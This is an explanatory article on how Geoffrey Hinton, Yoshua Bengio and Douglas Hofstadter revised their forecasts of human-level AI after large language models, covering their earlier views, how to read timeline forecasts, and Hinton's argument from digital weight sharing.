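# AI pioneers who sharply shortened their timelines after large language models

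## The researchers and the terms of a timeline forecast

Between March and August 2023, three senior researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, said publicly that they had been wrong about when a machine might have the intellectual abilities of a person. For most of their working lives, they had thought this was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. After seeing what large language models could do, they thought it might be close. These models are the programs behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

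People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use "timeline" to mean a person's estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Most timelines change a little from year to year, but those of these three men changed a lot within months. Two of the three had helped to invent the methods that surprised them. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton says that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he thought brains were better than the artificial networks he was building to mimic them.

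### The three researchers

Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and began graduate work on AI at Edinburgh in 1972. The idea of reaching AI through networks modelled on the brain was then in disrepute, as Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* recounts, but he kept working on it. In 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he showed that an algorithm called backpropagation let such networks form their own internal picture of the data. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in a prominent contest for recognising objects in images. He later worked at Google until spring 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

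Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI institute there. His paper "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", first published in 2000, is a direct ancestor of today's language models. His group also introduced a form of "attention", which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. In the years before 2023, he thought researchers had largely worked out what psychologists call system 1, fast intuition, and he was trying to give neural networks system 2, slow and deliberate reasoning.

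The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) gave its 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton and a colleague of Bengio's at Bell Labs, and he developed the type of network that became standard for images. According to ACM, the three were among a small group who stayed committed to neural networks in the early 2000s, when most of the field was sceptical.

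Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, worked outside deep learning, the tradition that Hinton and Bengio founded. He is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning 1979 book on how a self can arise from matter that has none. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview by Amy Jo Kim, he traced the book to a discovery he had made as a teenager. The logician Kurt Gödel had built a mathematical statement that refers to itself, inside a system designed to prevent such statements. Hofstadter saw a likeness to the brain, a physical object that somehow produces an "I". His own research dealt with analogy, through puzzles such as "ABC is to ABD as XYZ is to what?" So when language models impressed him, their success bore more on his theory of the mind than on any engineering programme.

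Hofstadter gave no forecast or probability. He told Kim that part of him said five years and part of him said 20, and that he really had no idea. His revision is a change of outlook and shouldn't be counted as a third dated forecast alongside the other two.

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are grouped together because each is on record as having held a long timeline and then a shorter one. Hinton told the New York Times, in remarks repeated by the German broadcaster DW, that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Bengio had thought they were decades to centuries away, and Hofstadter hundreds of years. Researchers are not included merely because they were alarmed about AI in 2023 or because someone else reported that their views had changed. For example, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that LeCun had also shortened his estimate (*Written Testimony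 of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), but that is Bengio's account of LeCun's view. Even for the three, the earlier figures are recollections from 2023, and people misremember what they used to believe, so statements from the earlier years deserve more weight where they exist.

### Neural networks, language models and scaling

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes out the steps and the computer follows them. A neural network learns from examples instead. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, which pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these weights hold what the network has learned. In training, the network makes a guess and an algorithm measures the error. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and so in which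 direction to adjust it. "Deep learning" means training a network with many layers this way.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text, mainly by predicting what comes next. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on to make some". The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to every fragment of a word), perhaps 60% to "tea", 15% to "coffee" and almost nothing to "bicycles". If the next word in the original text was "tea", the training algorithm gives the model a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "tea", which is −ln(0.6), or about 0.5. If the model had given "tea" only 1%, the penalty would have been about 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next example. To write, the trained model picks a word according to its probabilities,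 adds it to the text and predicts again.

Developers can train on a large share of the internet because nobody has to label the text, which already contains the answers. But predicting text can take more than remembering phrases. To predict the number after the equals sign in a sum that never appeared in its training text, a model needs something in its weights that does arithmetic. The three men had to decide, among other things, how far such abilities extend and whether "understanding" is the right word for them.

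Prediction is the first stage, which developers call pre-training. They then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify.

Scaling means improving a model by using more weights, more data and more computing power, with little change to its design. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), describes Hopfield's 1982 network, which had 30 units, 435 connections and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. Hopfield also tried 100 units, but his computer couldn't handle them. A large language model today can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers, at least two billion times as many. Researchers have found that performance improves fairly regularly with size, data and computing power, and they call these patterns scaling laws.

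If human-level AI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, its date is close to unknowable, and "decades" is a natural answer. If it mostly requires bigger computers, a forecaster can look at budgets and chip factories to estimate the date. The pioneers disagreed about which was true. In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while Bengio himself and LeCun thought that parts of reasoning were still missing.

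Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that recent gains have come increasingly from the refining stage and from extra computing power during use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier gains came largely from making models and their initial training bigger.

### What is supposed to arrive

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what they expect to happen by then. Human-level AI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, but AI could reach "most" years before it reaches "all". Bengio defined it for the Senate as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym, requiring human performance or better on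 "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and proposes scoring AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give people.

Journalists also vary the terms of a forecast, so a researcher's own wording is the better guide where it is available. A 2023 TIME profile of Bengio gave his and Hinton's estimate as 5 to 20 years until AI "outperforms humans at all tasks". Bengio used the same range in his own writing, but for human-level AI. A system could match people at most cognitive work well before it outperformed them at all tasks, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing.

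Hinton and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use "general-purpose AI" differently. In early 2023, Hinton used it to mean AI with broad, human-like ability, which did not exist yet. The report uses it for any system that can perform a variety of tasks, including ChatGPT. Under the report's definition, Hinton would have been predicting something that was already available.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bengio's "superhuman AI" is a somewhat lower bar, since it only has to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Hinton usually talked about machines "more intelligent than us" without saying by how much. Both men expected superhuman systems to follow fairly directly from human-level ones, which may be why they did not always distinguish between the two.

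### How to read a timeline

A full timeline would give the probability that the event has happened by each future year. Hardly anyone gives that much detail in an interview, so the public gets summaries.

One useful summary of a forecast is the median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) quotes Hinton in June 2024 as giving even odds that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years, so his median was 2044. He thought it was as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never.

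An interval gives a range of dates and the probability that the event falls within it. The clearest example from the three researchers is in Bengio's August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, where he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away "with 90% confidence". That means a 90% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2043. His forecast does not specify how the remaining 10% divides between earlier and later dates. It also does not specify the median, which could be 2031 or 2040 and still fit what he wrote.

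In a television interview in March 2023, Hinton said that general-purpose AI "may be 20 years or less" away. This gives an upper limit but no probability, so someone who expected general-purpose AI in either 2026 or 2042 could have said it. His "maybe only five years", from a radio report two months later (KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023)), gives an early possibility but no indication of how likely it is or how much later the date might be. He was more informative in an interview that Technology Times reposted, where he said five to 20 years but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. This answer conveys a rough distribution, though without numerical probabilities, with most of the weight in the middle and a long tail of later dates.

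Loose phrasing can also make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. Taken literally, Hinton's "five to 20 years" in 2023 puts most of the probability before 2043, while his later forecast of even odds by 2044 puts only about half of it there. That would mean his timeline got longer between the two interviews, but he was probably just using round numbers. Such small differences between interviews are weak evidence of a changed forecast, while a drop from 30 to 50 years down to five to 20 is much stronger evidence.

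A forecast given as a number of years can also mislead, because the date it implies depends on when it was made. A researcher who said "20 years" in 2023 and says "20 years" again in 2026 has moved the predicted date from 2043 to 2046.

### Arrival, risk and the time left to regulate

Press reports often confuse three quantities: when the technology will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how long governments have to set rules. Suppose a researcher says in a 2023 interview that her median for human-level AI is 2040 (her timeline), that she sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 (her risk estimate), and that governments have about three years to act (her policy window). The headline "Expert: three years until AI catastrophe" would wrongly present her policy window as a forecast of when a catastrophe will happen.

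The three are connected, but they can change separately. Suppose Lind reached her 10% by estimating a 70% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe by then. If a run of impressive new models leads her to raise the 70% to 90%, her risk estimate climbs to about 13%, although she thinks the technology is exactly as dangerous as before. If researchers instead find a good way to control such systems, the one-in-seven chance falls and so does her risk estimate, while her median stays at 2040. Her policy window also depends on other things, such as how long a legislature takes to pass a law and how soon companies become too entrenched to regulate, so it can close many years before human-level AI arrives.

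In his Senate testimony in the summer of 2023, Bengio put human-level AI between a few years and a couple of decades away. He called the possibility of arrival within five years "particularly worrisome", because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer than that to deal with the threats. Nine days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) warned a working group of the US government's AI advisory committee of direct threats to democracy and national security in one to three years. That figure concerned people misusing AI, which does not require human-level AI. A reporter could have quoted "one to three years", "five years" or "a couple of decades" as his timeline, but only the last was his estimate of the latest that human-level AI would arrive.

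## What they expected before 2020 and why

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all described their old expectations in 2023, after giving them up. What each said about the future of AI before 2020 mostly supports these recollections. But only Hinton gave dates, and Hofstadter had been frightened for years before he announced a change of mind.

### Hinton and the brain

In 2015, after giving the keynote at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London, Hinton talked with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* dealt with the danger of losing control of machines much smarter than people. Hinton did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, according to The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), also known as "The Doomsday Invention". That was at least 55 years away, slightly further than the "30 to 50 years or even longer"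 that Hinton remembered expecting when he looked back in 2023. It was also later than the median of 2050 in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers.

The remark is weak evidence of what Hinton expected. He made it in a crowd at the end of a conference and gave no probability, and the journalist supplied the term "A.I." for what would not arrive before 2070. Hinton gave more considered answers three years later in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford let each of them revise the transcript.

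Hinton told Ford that he didn't expect a single general-purpose machine like the android in Star Trek, and that general reasoning would take "quite a long time". Ford then suggested a more definite target, a two-hour Turing test, in which a machine has to converse as well as a person. Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" that this would happen in 10 to 100 years, or between 2028 and 2118, and a very small chance that it would happen before the end of the 2020s. He also saw a big chance that something else would wipe out humanity within the century.

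The near end of that range is about 40 years earlier than 2070, but Hinton may not have changed his mind since 2015, because holding a good conversation for two hours may be easier than whatever he had in mind at the Royal Society. He also expected progress to be uneven, with networks far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and reasoning among the last to come. For example, he thought networks would interpret medical images much better than people while remaining much worse at reasoning about them. (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that in 2016 he had predicted AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and that he later admitted this was wrong.) So he could be very optimistic about a particular skill and still think human-level AI was generations away.

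He already had some of his later worries. At the Royal Society he remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he told Ford that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats than AI, and that people should worry about those instead. His long timeline may explain how he held both views, since a real danger can be a low priority if it is 50 years away.

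Hinton's timeline was long, by his account, because he thought brains learned better than artificial networks and that the way to improve a network was therefore to make it more like a brain. He recalled the belief about brains in 2023, but what he told Ford in 2018 clearly reflects the research programme that went with it. Backpropagation was the mainstay of deep learning and he had no wish to drop it, but he saw reasons to think that the brain learned in some other way. If it did, he said, its method would be "an interesting candidate for artificial systems". His latest project, a network design called Capsules, also took inspiration from the brain. He described it as complicated and speculative, with some small successes so far.

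Hinton wanted to use the brain's basic principles rather than copy it in detail, because computer chips are too different from neurons. An experience he described to Ford may help explain why he rated those principles so highly. As a psychology student, he trained young children to point at the odd one out of three objects. Then he showed them a yellow triangle, a yellow circle and a red circle, to see whether they paid more attention to colour or to shape. One five-year-old pointed at the red circle and told him, "You've painted that one the wrong color." The boy had worked out the task, noticed that this example broke the pattern and guessed what mistake the experimenter had made. Hinton knew of no model in psychology that could account for anything so complex, and he gave up on the field.

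The argument that human-level AI had to wait until someone discovered how the brain learns rested on a weak assumption, that a machine could not get there by a less brain-like route. Hinton understood the route that developers would take, and he described to Ford how a network could learn by predicting the next word in a text, as large language models do. His low odds on a two-hour conversation before 2030 suggest he did not think this method would go nearly so far so soon.

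### Bengio's missing ingredients

The phrase "decades to centuries" comes from the essay Bengio published in August 2023. Five years earlier, when Ford pressed him for a best guess, he refused. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that it would not happen in the next few years. He borrowed LeCun's image of climbing a hill and seeing more hills from the top, and he thought it impossible to tell how many there were.

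Bengio told Ford that he thought human-level AI was far off. He called self-improving superintelligence "science fiction", while allowing that things might be different in a few decades. But nothing in the interview supports the figure of "centuries" that he gave in 2023. He may have put that number, in hindsight, on an expectation he had once declined to quantify, which makes the size of his revision harder to measure than Hinton's.

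His reasons are much better documented. He thought that neural networks had intuition but lacked deliberate, "system 2" reasoning. He told Ford that they might only need more data or computing power, but he and many colleagues believed that basic ingredients were also missing.

One obstacle was causal reasoning. A network that only observes data learns which things tend to occur together. It could learn to predict storms from falling barometers without learning that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. Bengio thought a machine would have to act on its surroundings and see the results to learn such things, and laboratories including his own were building virtual worlds where software agents could try this.

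He also thought that networks coped badly with situations unlike those in their training data. His example was that someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and use what they know about cars, roads and people to work out what to do. The networks of 2018 depended on the statistics of their training examples, which people often had to label by hand, possibly by the hundreds of millions.

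The remaining ability was combining known concepts in new ways. Someone who knows about bicycles and ice can work out that a bicycle made of ice would melt in the sun, that it would be slippery to sit on, and that a magnet wouldn't stick to it, even if they have never come across the idea before. Older AI programs, which applied rules to symbols, could combine information step by step but did not learn. Bengio wanted networks to do this kind of combining with parts that learn.

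He wanted to improve deep learning with new architectures and new ways of training. He told Ford that the brain is itself all neural networks, and he rejected the idea of attaching a network to an old-fashioned reasoning program. His group had introduced attention, which he described as central to the success of machine translation. A new structural idea had made that ability possible, so it was reasonable to suppose that reasoning would need another one.

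Bengio also told Ford that a computer that "just read lots and lots of text" would struggle to grasp what the words meant unless something tied them to images, objects or actions. Large language models probably challenged this part of his case most directly, because they learned mainly from text.

A list of missing abilities describes only the systems of the day. A network that fails at causal questions might lack an essential idea, or it might be too small and trained on too little data, and the two are hard to tell apart until somebody builds a bigger network. In 2014, networks in Bengio's laboratory began to write captions for photographs, and he told Ford that a year earlier he would have said it couldn't be done so soon. According to The New Yorker, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would take at least 20 more years of basic research.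 Google announced a captioning network a month later.

The captions surprised Bengio, but he saw the surprise as limited to one task. He still thought the systems needed more data and fundamental advances before they would really understand an image. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that because human-level AI had seemed so far away in those years, he and others imagined it would probably work quite differently from the methods of the time. That made those methods look like poor evidence about when human-level AI would come, so he and others continued to think it was far away.

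### Hofstadter and the letter puzzles

Hofstadter believed that thinking was mostly making analogies, by which he meant something much broader than the word pairs in school tests. When people call a new scandal "another Watergate", they have seen that two very different sets of events share an underlying structure. He thought that people do this constantly, usually without noticing, and that concepts themselves come from it.

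To study the process, he reduced it to strings of letters. With Melanie Mitchell, then his doctoral student, he created Copycat, a program that Porchlight Books' *About Melanie Mitchell* describes as making "creative analogies in an idealized world". In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must make the same change to another string. Given ijk, nearly everyone answers ijl, silently adopting the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet".

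The rule fails for xyz, because z has no next letter and the puzzle's alphabet does not wrap round to a. Reading the original change literally, as "replace the last letter with d", gives xyd, which is consistent but crude. A better answer uses the reason the solver got stuck, which is that xyz is at the end of the alphabet, just as abc is at the beginning. The two strings are mirror images, so "last letter" should become "first letter", and "next in the alphabet" should become "previous in the alphabet". Replacing x with the letter before it gives wyz.

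The puzzle doesn't require this answer. To reach it, the solver has to drop one description of the situation and find another in which the two cases match. Hofstadter considered that shift a small-scale example of thought. Writing a program that could do it with 26 letters was a research achievement. People do it with everything they know, so a machine with the same fluency seemed very far off.

He regarded the brain as a physical machine and could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in flesh, so he never thought it impossible for a machine to have full human intelligence. But he expected that it would take a system about as complex as the brain and organised along broadly similar lines.

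### Chess, music and translation

Chess was an early test of this view. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even then.

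In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the match but lost a second one the following year. Deep Blue examined huge numbers of possible moves and could do nothing except play chess. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He argued that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

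Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, drew the opposite conclusion in the same report. Deep Blue recognised useless possibilities and discarded them, as a human player does, instead of looking at every move, and Simon was willing to call that thinking. Hofstadter's position is defensible, given how little else Deep Blue could do. But it implies that no success at any task can show that a machine thinks, because each success would only show that the task never needed thought.

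Hofstadter was less relaxed about music. In 1996 he ranked music and literature above chess because they needed emotional depth, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level. A program called EMI was already writing pieces in the style of famous composers. Mitchell's 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, describes a lecture by Hofstadter at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and Hofstadter asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty thought EMI's piece was the Chopin. Hofstadter was shocked, and this time he did not conclude that the art was more mechanical than he had supposed.

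By January 2018, when The Atlantic published Hofstadter's essay on Google Translate, the program was using neural networks of the kind that Hinton and Bengio had developed. Hofstadter wanted to know whether it could translate well without understanding anything. One of his tests, which ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) reproduces, concerns a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not with the owner. *Voiture* (car) is feminine, so both "his car" and "her car" become *sa voiture*. Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which a French reader would take to mean "her car and her car" or "his car and his car". Adding *à lui* (his) and *à elle* (hers) easily fixes this, but to see the need for it, a translator has to picture the couple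 and notice that the sentence no longer distinguishes his car from hers.

In a passage quoted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*, Hofstadter describes absorbing the ideas of a text until they set off a "halo" of related scenes in his mind, and only then looking for words in the other language. The car test shows what can go wrong without that step, but it is weaker evidence of how far away a better program was. A system that follows the words too closely is likely to get the sentence wrong, and one failure doesn't reveal whether the remedy is understanding or more training. Hofstadter also set a high standard, and Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) objected that he was criticising the program for not translating as well as he did.

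### Hofstadter's early fears

In public, Hofstadter was often a confident sceptic, but he had followed talk of the "singularity" for years. This is the idea that AI will learn to improve itself and quickly surpass people. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil perhaps its most visible exponent. Hofstadter organised two meetings on it, one at his university in 1999 and the other at Stanford a year later. In an interview published in January 2007, he admitted that he hadn't expected a car to drive itself across the Nevada desert so soon. Progress was "a little faster than I would have thought", he said, though the car still seemed to him closer to a thermostat than to a mind.

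The following year Hofstadter said he was very glad AI still had a long way to go. Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as saying that real progress towards human intelligence would have left him "extremely upset", because it would have suggested that human minds were not deep. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him as saying in the same interview that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, it "would spell the end of human life". He strongly wanted human-level AI to be far away, which is a reason to discount his confidence in his arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

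Hofstadter was less confident in private. Mitchell's book opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where he told about 20 engineers that he was terrified. Until recently, in Mitchell's account, he had thought there was no chance of human-level AI in his lifetime or even his children's. He remained "very skeptical" of Kurzweil's forecasts, but now thought that Kurzweil might be right about everything except the dates, and that people might not notice until computers had already overtaken them. Mitchell took the quotations from an interview with him after the meeting, and says they match what he told the engineers.

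She found that Hofstadter's fear baffled the engineers, several of whom expected human-level AI within 30 years and saw nothing terrible in it. She came to understand that he was afraid intelligence and creativity might be too easy to produce, and that the mind of a Chopin might amount to a "bag of tricks".

Hofstadter had expressed some of this fear publicly. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he wrote that the idea of machines replacing human translators "frightens and revolts me". He said much less in public about his doubts over the timing. When he announced in 2023 that he had been wrong, he had suspected it for at least nine years. His change of mind was therefore slower than it looked, and it began before large language models existed.

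### Brains, missing abilities and the nature of thought

Different kinds of evidence would count against each man's reasons for expecting slow progress. Hinton was comparing artificial networks with brains, so a network that learned better than a brain without being more like one would weaken his argument. Bengio's list was the easiest to check, since anyone could give a new system an unfamiliar problem and see how it did. Hofstadter's view of thought was the hardest to refute, because he could always respond as he had to Deep Blue and decide that the task didn't require thought. But each time he did so, he had fewer tasks left that he believed required it. He had already given up chess, EMI had shaken his confidence about music, and in 2018 he was arguing that translation required thought.

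Hofstadter also had the best reason to expect a long wait, because if a thinking machine must be about as intricate as a brain, no single discovery will produce one. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, were waiting for ideas that nobody had yet had, which might take a century or turn up next year. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, used to warn colleagues how unpredictable such ideas are with a story from physics, which The New Yorker retells. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

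## Hinton's revision in 2023: the argument from digital computation

In early 2023, Hinton stopped believing that building human-level AI required first discovering how the brain learns. He came to think that digital computers might already learn in a better way than brains do, and he cut his estimate from several decades to between 5 and 20 years.

### The interviews of March and May

Hinton first signaled this revision publicly in an interview with CBS. According to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), the interview took place at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March, and CBS published it on 25 March. In a transcript of the relevant part, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he says that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in "20-50 years", and that he now thinks it "may be 20 years or less". When the interviewer asked whether five years was silly, Hinton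 wouldn't completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March, two weeks after the recording, so the public release can't have prompted this first revision. By May, however, Hinton was citing GPT-4 among his reasons.

On 1 May, the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. He had worked there since 2013, when Google paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). This time he described his old expectation as 30 to 50 years or even longer. Within days he gave the Guardian his estimate of five to 20 years.

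Hinton said he resigned from Google partly because he was 75 and found that he forgot things when he programmed. He also wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider Google's business. Some of the international coverage presented his resignation as a protest against Google, but he told the Guardian, in the interview that Technology Times reposted, that his praise of the company would be more credible if he didn't work there.

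His two versions of the old estimate may refer to different things. He told CBS about "general purpose AI", but the later figure was for machines smarter than people, which he might have expected to take longer. Or he may have been remembering loosely. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, reports a third version in WNYC Studios' radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton*. He says Hinton had thought AI might take 100 years to get where it already was in 2023. The size of the revision depends on which version is right, but in all of them Hinton had once thought that 20 years was about the earliest it could happen, and now he thought it would probably happen sooner.

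### Mortal computation

Hinton came to his argument through a project to save electricity. During his last few years at Google, he was trying to design AI hardware that worked more like a brain, which by his figure uses thirty watts. If the project succeeded, AI would go "from using a megawatt to thirty watts", he told Rothman in the profile that Chip Scanlan later annotated for Nieman Storyboard.

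Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication and addition. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. A digital chip stores each weight as a number and does the arithmetic with transistors that switch on and off. This uses a lot of energy, but every chip gives the same answer. An analogue chip can instead store each weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component. If the signal is a voltage V and the conductance is G, the current is G × V, so the component multiplies the two numbers by conducting. Currents that flow into the same wire add up.

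No two analogue components are exactly alike, and a network that learned on an analogue chip would come to rely on that chip's quirks. Its weights would be useless on any other chip. Everything the network had learned would be lost when the chip failed, so Hinton called this "mortal computation". A digital network is immortal by comparison, because anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on new hardware.

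A mortal machine could pass on its knowledge only by teaching another machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) writes that a younger machine would have to mimic the outputs of an older one, and that education is "a slow and painful process". He had devised a method called distillation, in which a large network teaches a smaller one by passing on the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers, as well as the right answer. He compared it to an art teacher who shows the class a Titian and adds that parts of it are surprisingly like a Raphael. The pupils learn more from this than from the artist's name alone, but they still learn only one picture at a time.

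Analogue hardware also ruled out the best learning method, backpropagation, which needs an accurate description of how every component behaves. Nobody has such a description for a chip whose components each have their own quirks. Some learning methods don't need one, and Hinton planned to present one of these methods in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, according to the abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). But he thought backpropagation scaled much better than any of them.

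Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) describes how Hinton's AI got worse the more it resembled a brain. For 50 years he had expected the opposite. On a panel at MIT that autumn (transcript in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*), he said he had changed his mind "this spring", while thinking about analogue computation. He also suggested that evolution had never produced digital intelligence because it takes too much energy. If he is right, brains show how much intelligence is possible on 30 watts, and a system with more power might do better.

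### Copies that pool what they learn

Working on mortal machines, which cannot share weights, made Hinton see how much digital systems gain by sharing them. If a developer runs three copies of a network on different texts, and one weight is 0.50 in all of them, backpropagation might give a change of +0.03 for that weight in the first copy, −0.01 in the second and +0.04 in the third. The copies exchange these figures and each applies the average, +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. The same happens to every other weight, so the copies remain identical and can go on to new texts.

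For a single step, this gives exactly the result that one network would get by learning from all three texts together. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the errors on the three texts, and ∇ stands for the list of slopes that backpropagation calculates, one for each weight, then

(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + ∇L₃) / 3 = ∇[(L₁ + L₂ + L₃) / 3].

Averaging the copies' slopes gives the slope of their average error. This holds for any number of copies, and Hinton usually talked about 10,000.

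At a technology conference in early May, Hinton explained why this mattered, in a talk transcribed as Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He asked the audience to imagine one doctor who has seen 1,000 patients and another who has seen 100 million. The first will probably never see a disease that affects one person in 100,000, while the second will have seen about 1,000 cases and may have noticed patterns in them that no human doctor could.

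People can't pool their experience like this because their brains are wired differently. Hinton told Rothman that even if one person could list the strengths of all the connections in their brain, the list would be no use to anyone else.

He often put the point more strongly, saying that when one copy learns something, all of them know it, which is a simplification. If only one copy in 10,000 trains on a given fact, averaging shrinks that fact's effect on the shared weights to a ten-thousandth of what it would have been had that copy trained alone. Developers can partly make up for this by updating the weights in larger steps, but in practice a network learns best what appears repeatedly in its training data.

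### Sixteen trillion bits and a sentence

Hinton liked to compare the two ways of sharing knowledge by how much information they transmit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Sending a full set of weight changes for a model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes 16 trillion bits. This takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second.

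A sentence carries about 100 bits. It has perhaps 100 letters, and English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit on average. A speaker would need 160 billion sentences to convey 16 trillion bits, which would take about 25,000 years at one sentence every five seconds without a break.

Hinton's own figures were similar. In a talk quoted in online notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he estimated that a sentence conveys a few hundred bits, while models can share trillions of bits a second. He concluded that models were "billions of times better than us at sharing information". The abstract of another lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the advantage as "millions of times".

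But the number of bits sent is a poor measure of the knowledge gained. Suppose one copy of the model reads a single 100-bit sentence and works out its weight changes. It could send the other copies all 16 trillion bits of those changes, or it could send them the sentence, and they could work out the same changes because they have the same weights. The longer message therefore contains no more knowledge about the world than the sentence does. Even a million such sentences would total only 100 million bits, and the weight changes would be 160,000 times as large.

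Weight sharing lets each copy of a network learn from data that only other copies have processed. With 10,000 copies, a network can process in one day what would take a single copy 27 years. This is an enormous advantage in speed only, and the comparison of bits greatly exaggerates it.

The comparison also understates how much a sentence can convey. "The bridge is down" carries few bits, but a driver who hears it can work out that the journey will take longer, that the other road will be busy and that the delivery will be late, because the driver already has most of the knowledge needed.

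People also pool knowledge, more slowly, by writing it down. No one knows everything in a library, but anyone can look it up, and language models got most of their knowledge from the same written record. At the MIT panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Although language models can contain far more knowledge than any one person, they have so far mostly been catching up with what people know collectively.

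### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton's other main reason was how much the models knew for their size. He told the May conference that a large language model had about a trillion connections and a person about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 probably knew 1,000 times as much as a person. Taken literally, that is 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. His explanation was that backpropagation "may be a much much better learning algorithm than what we've got".

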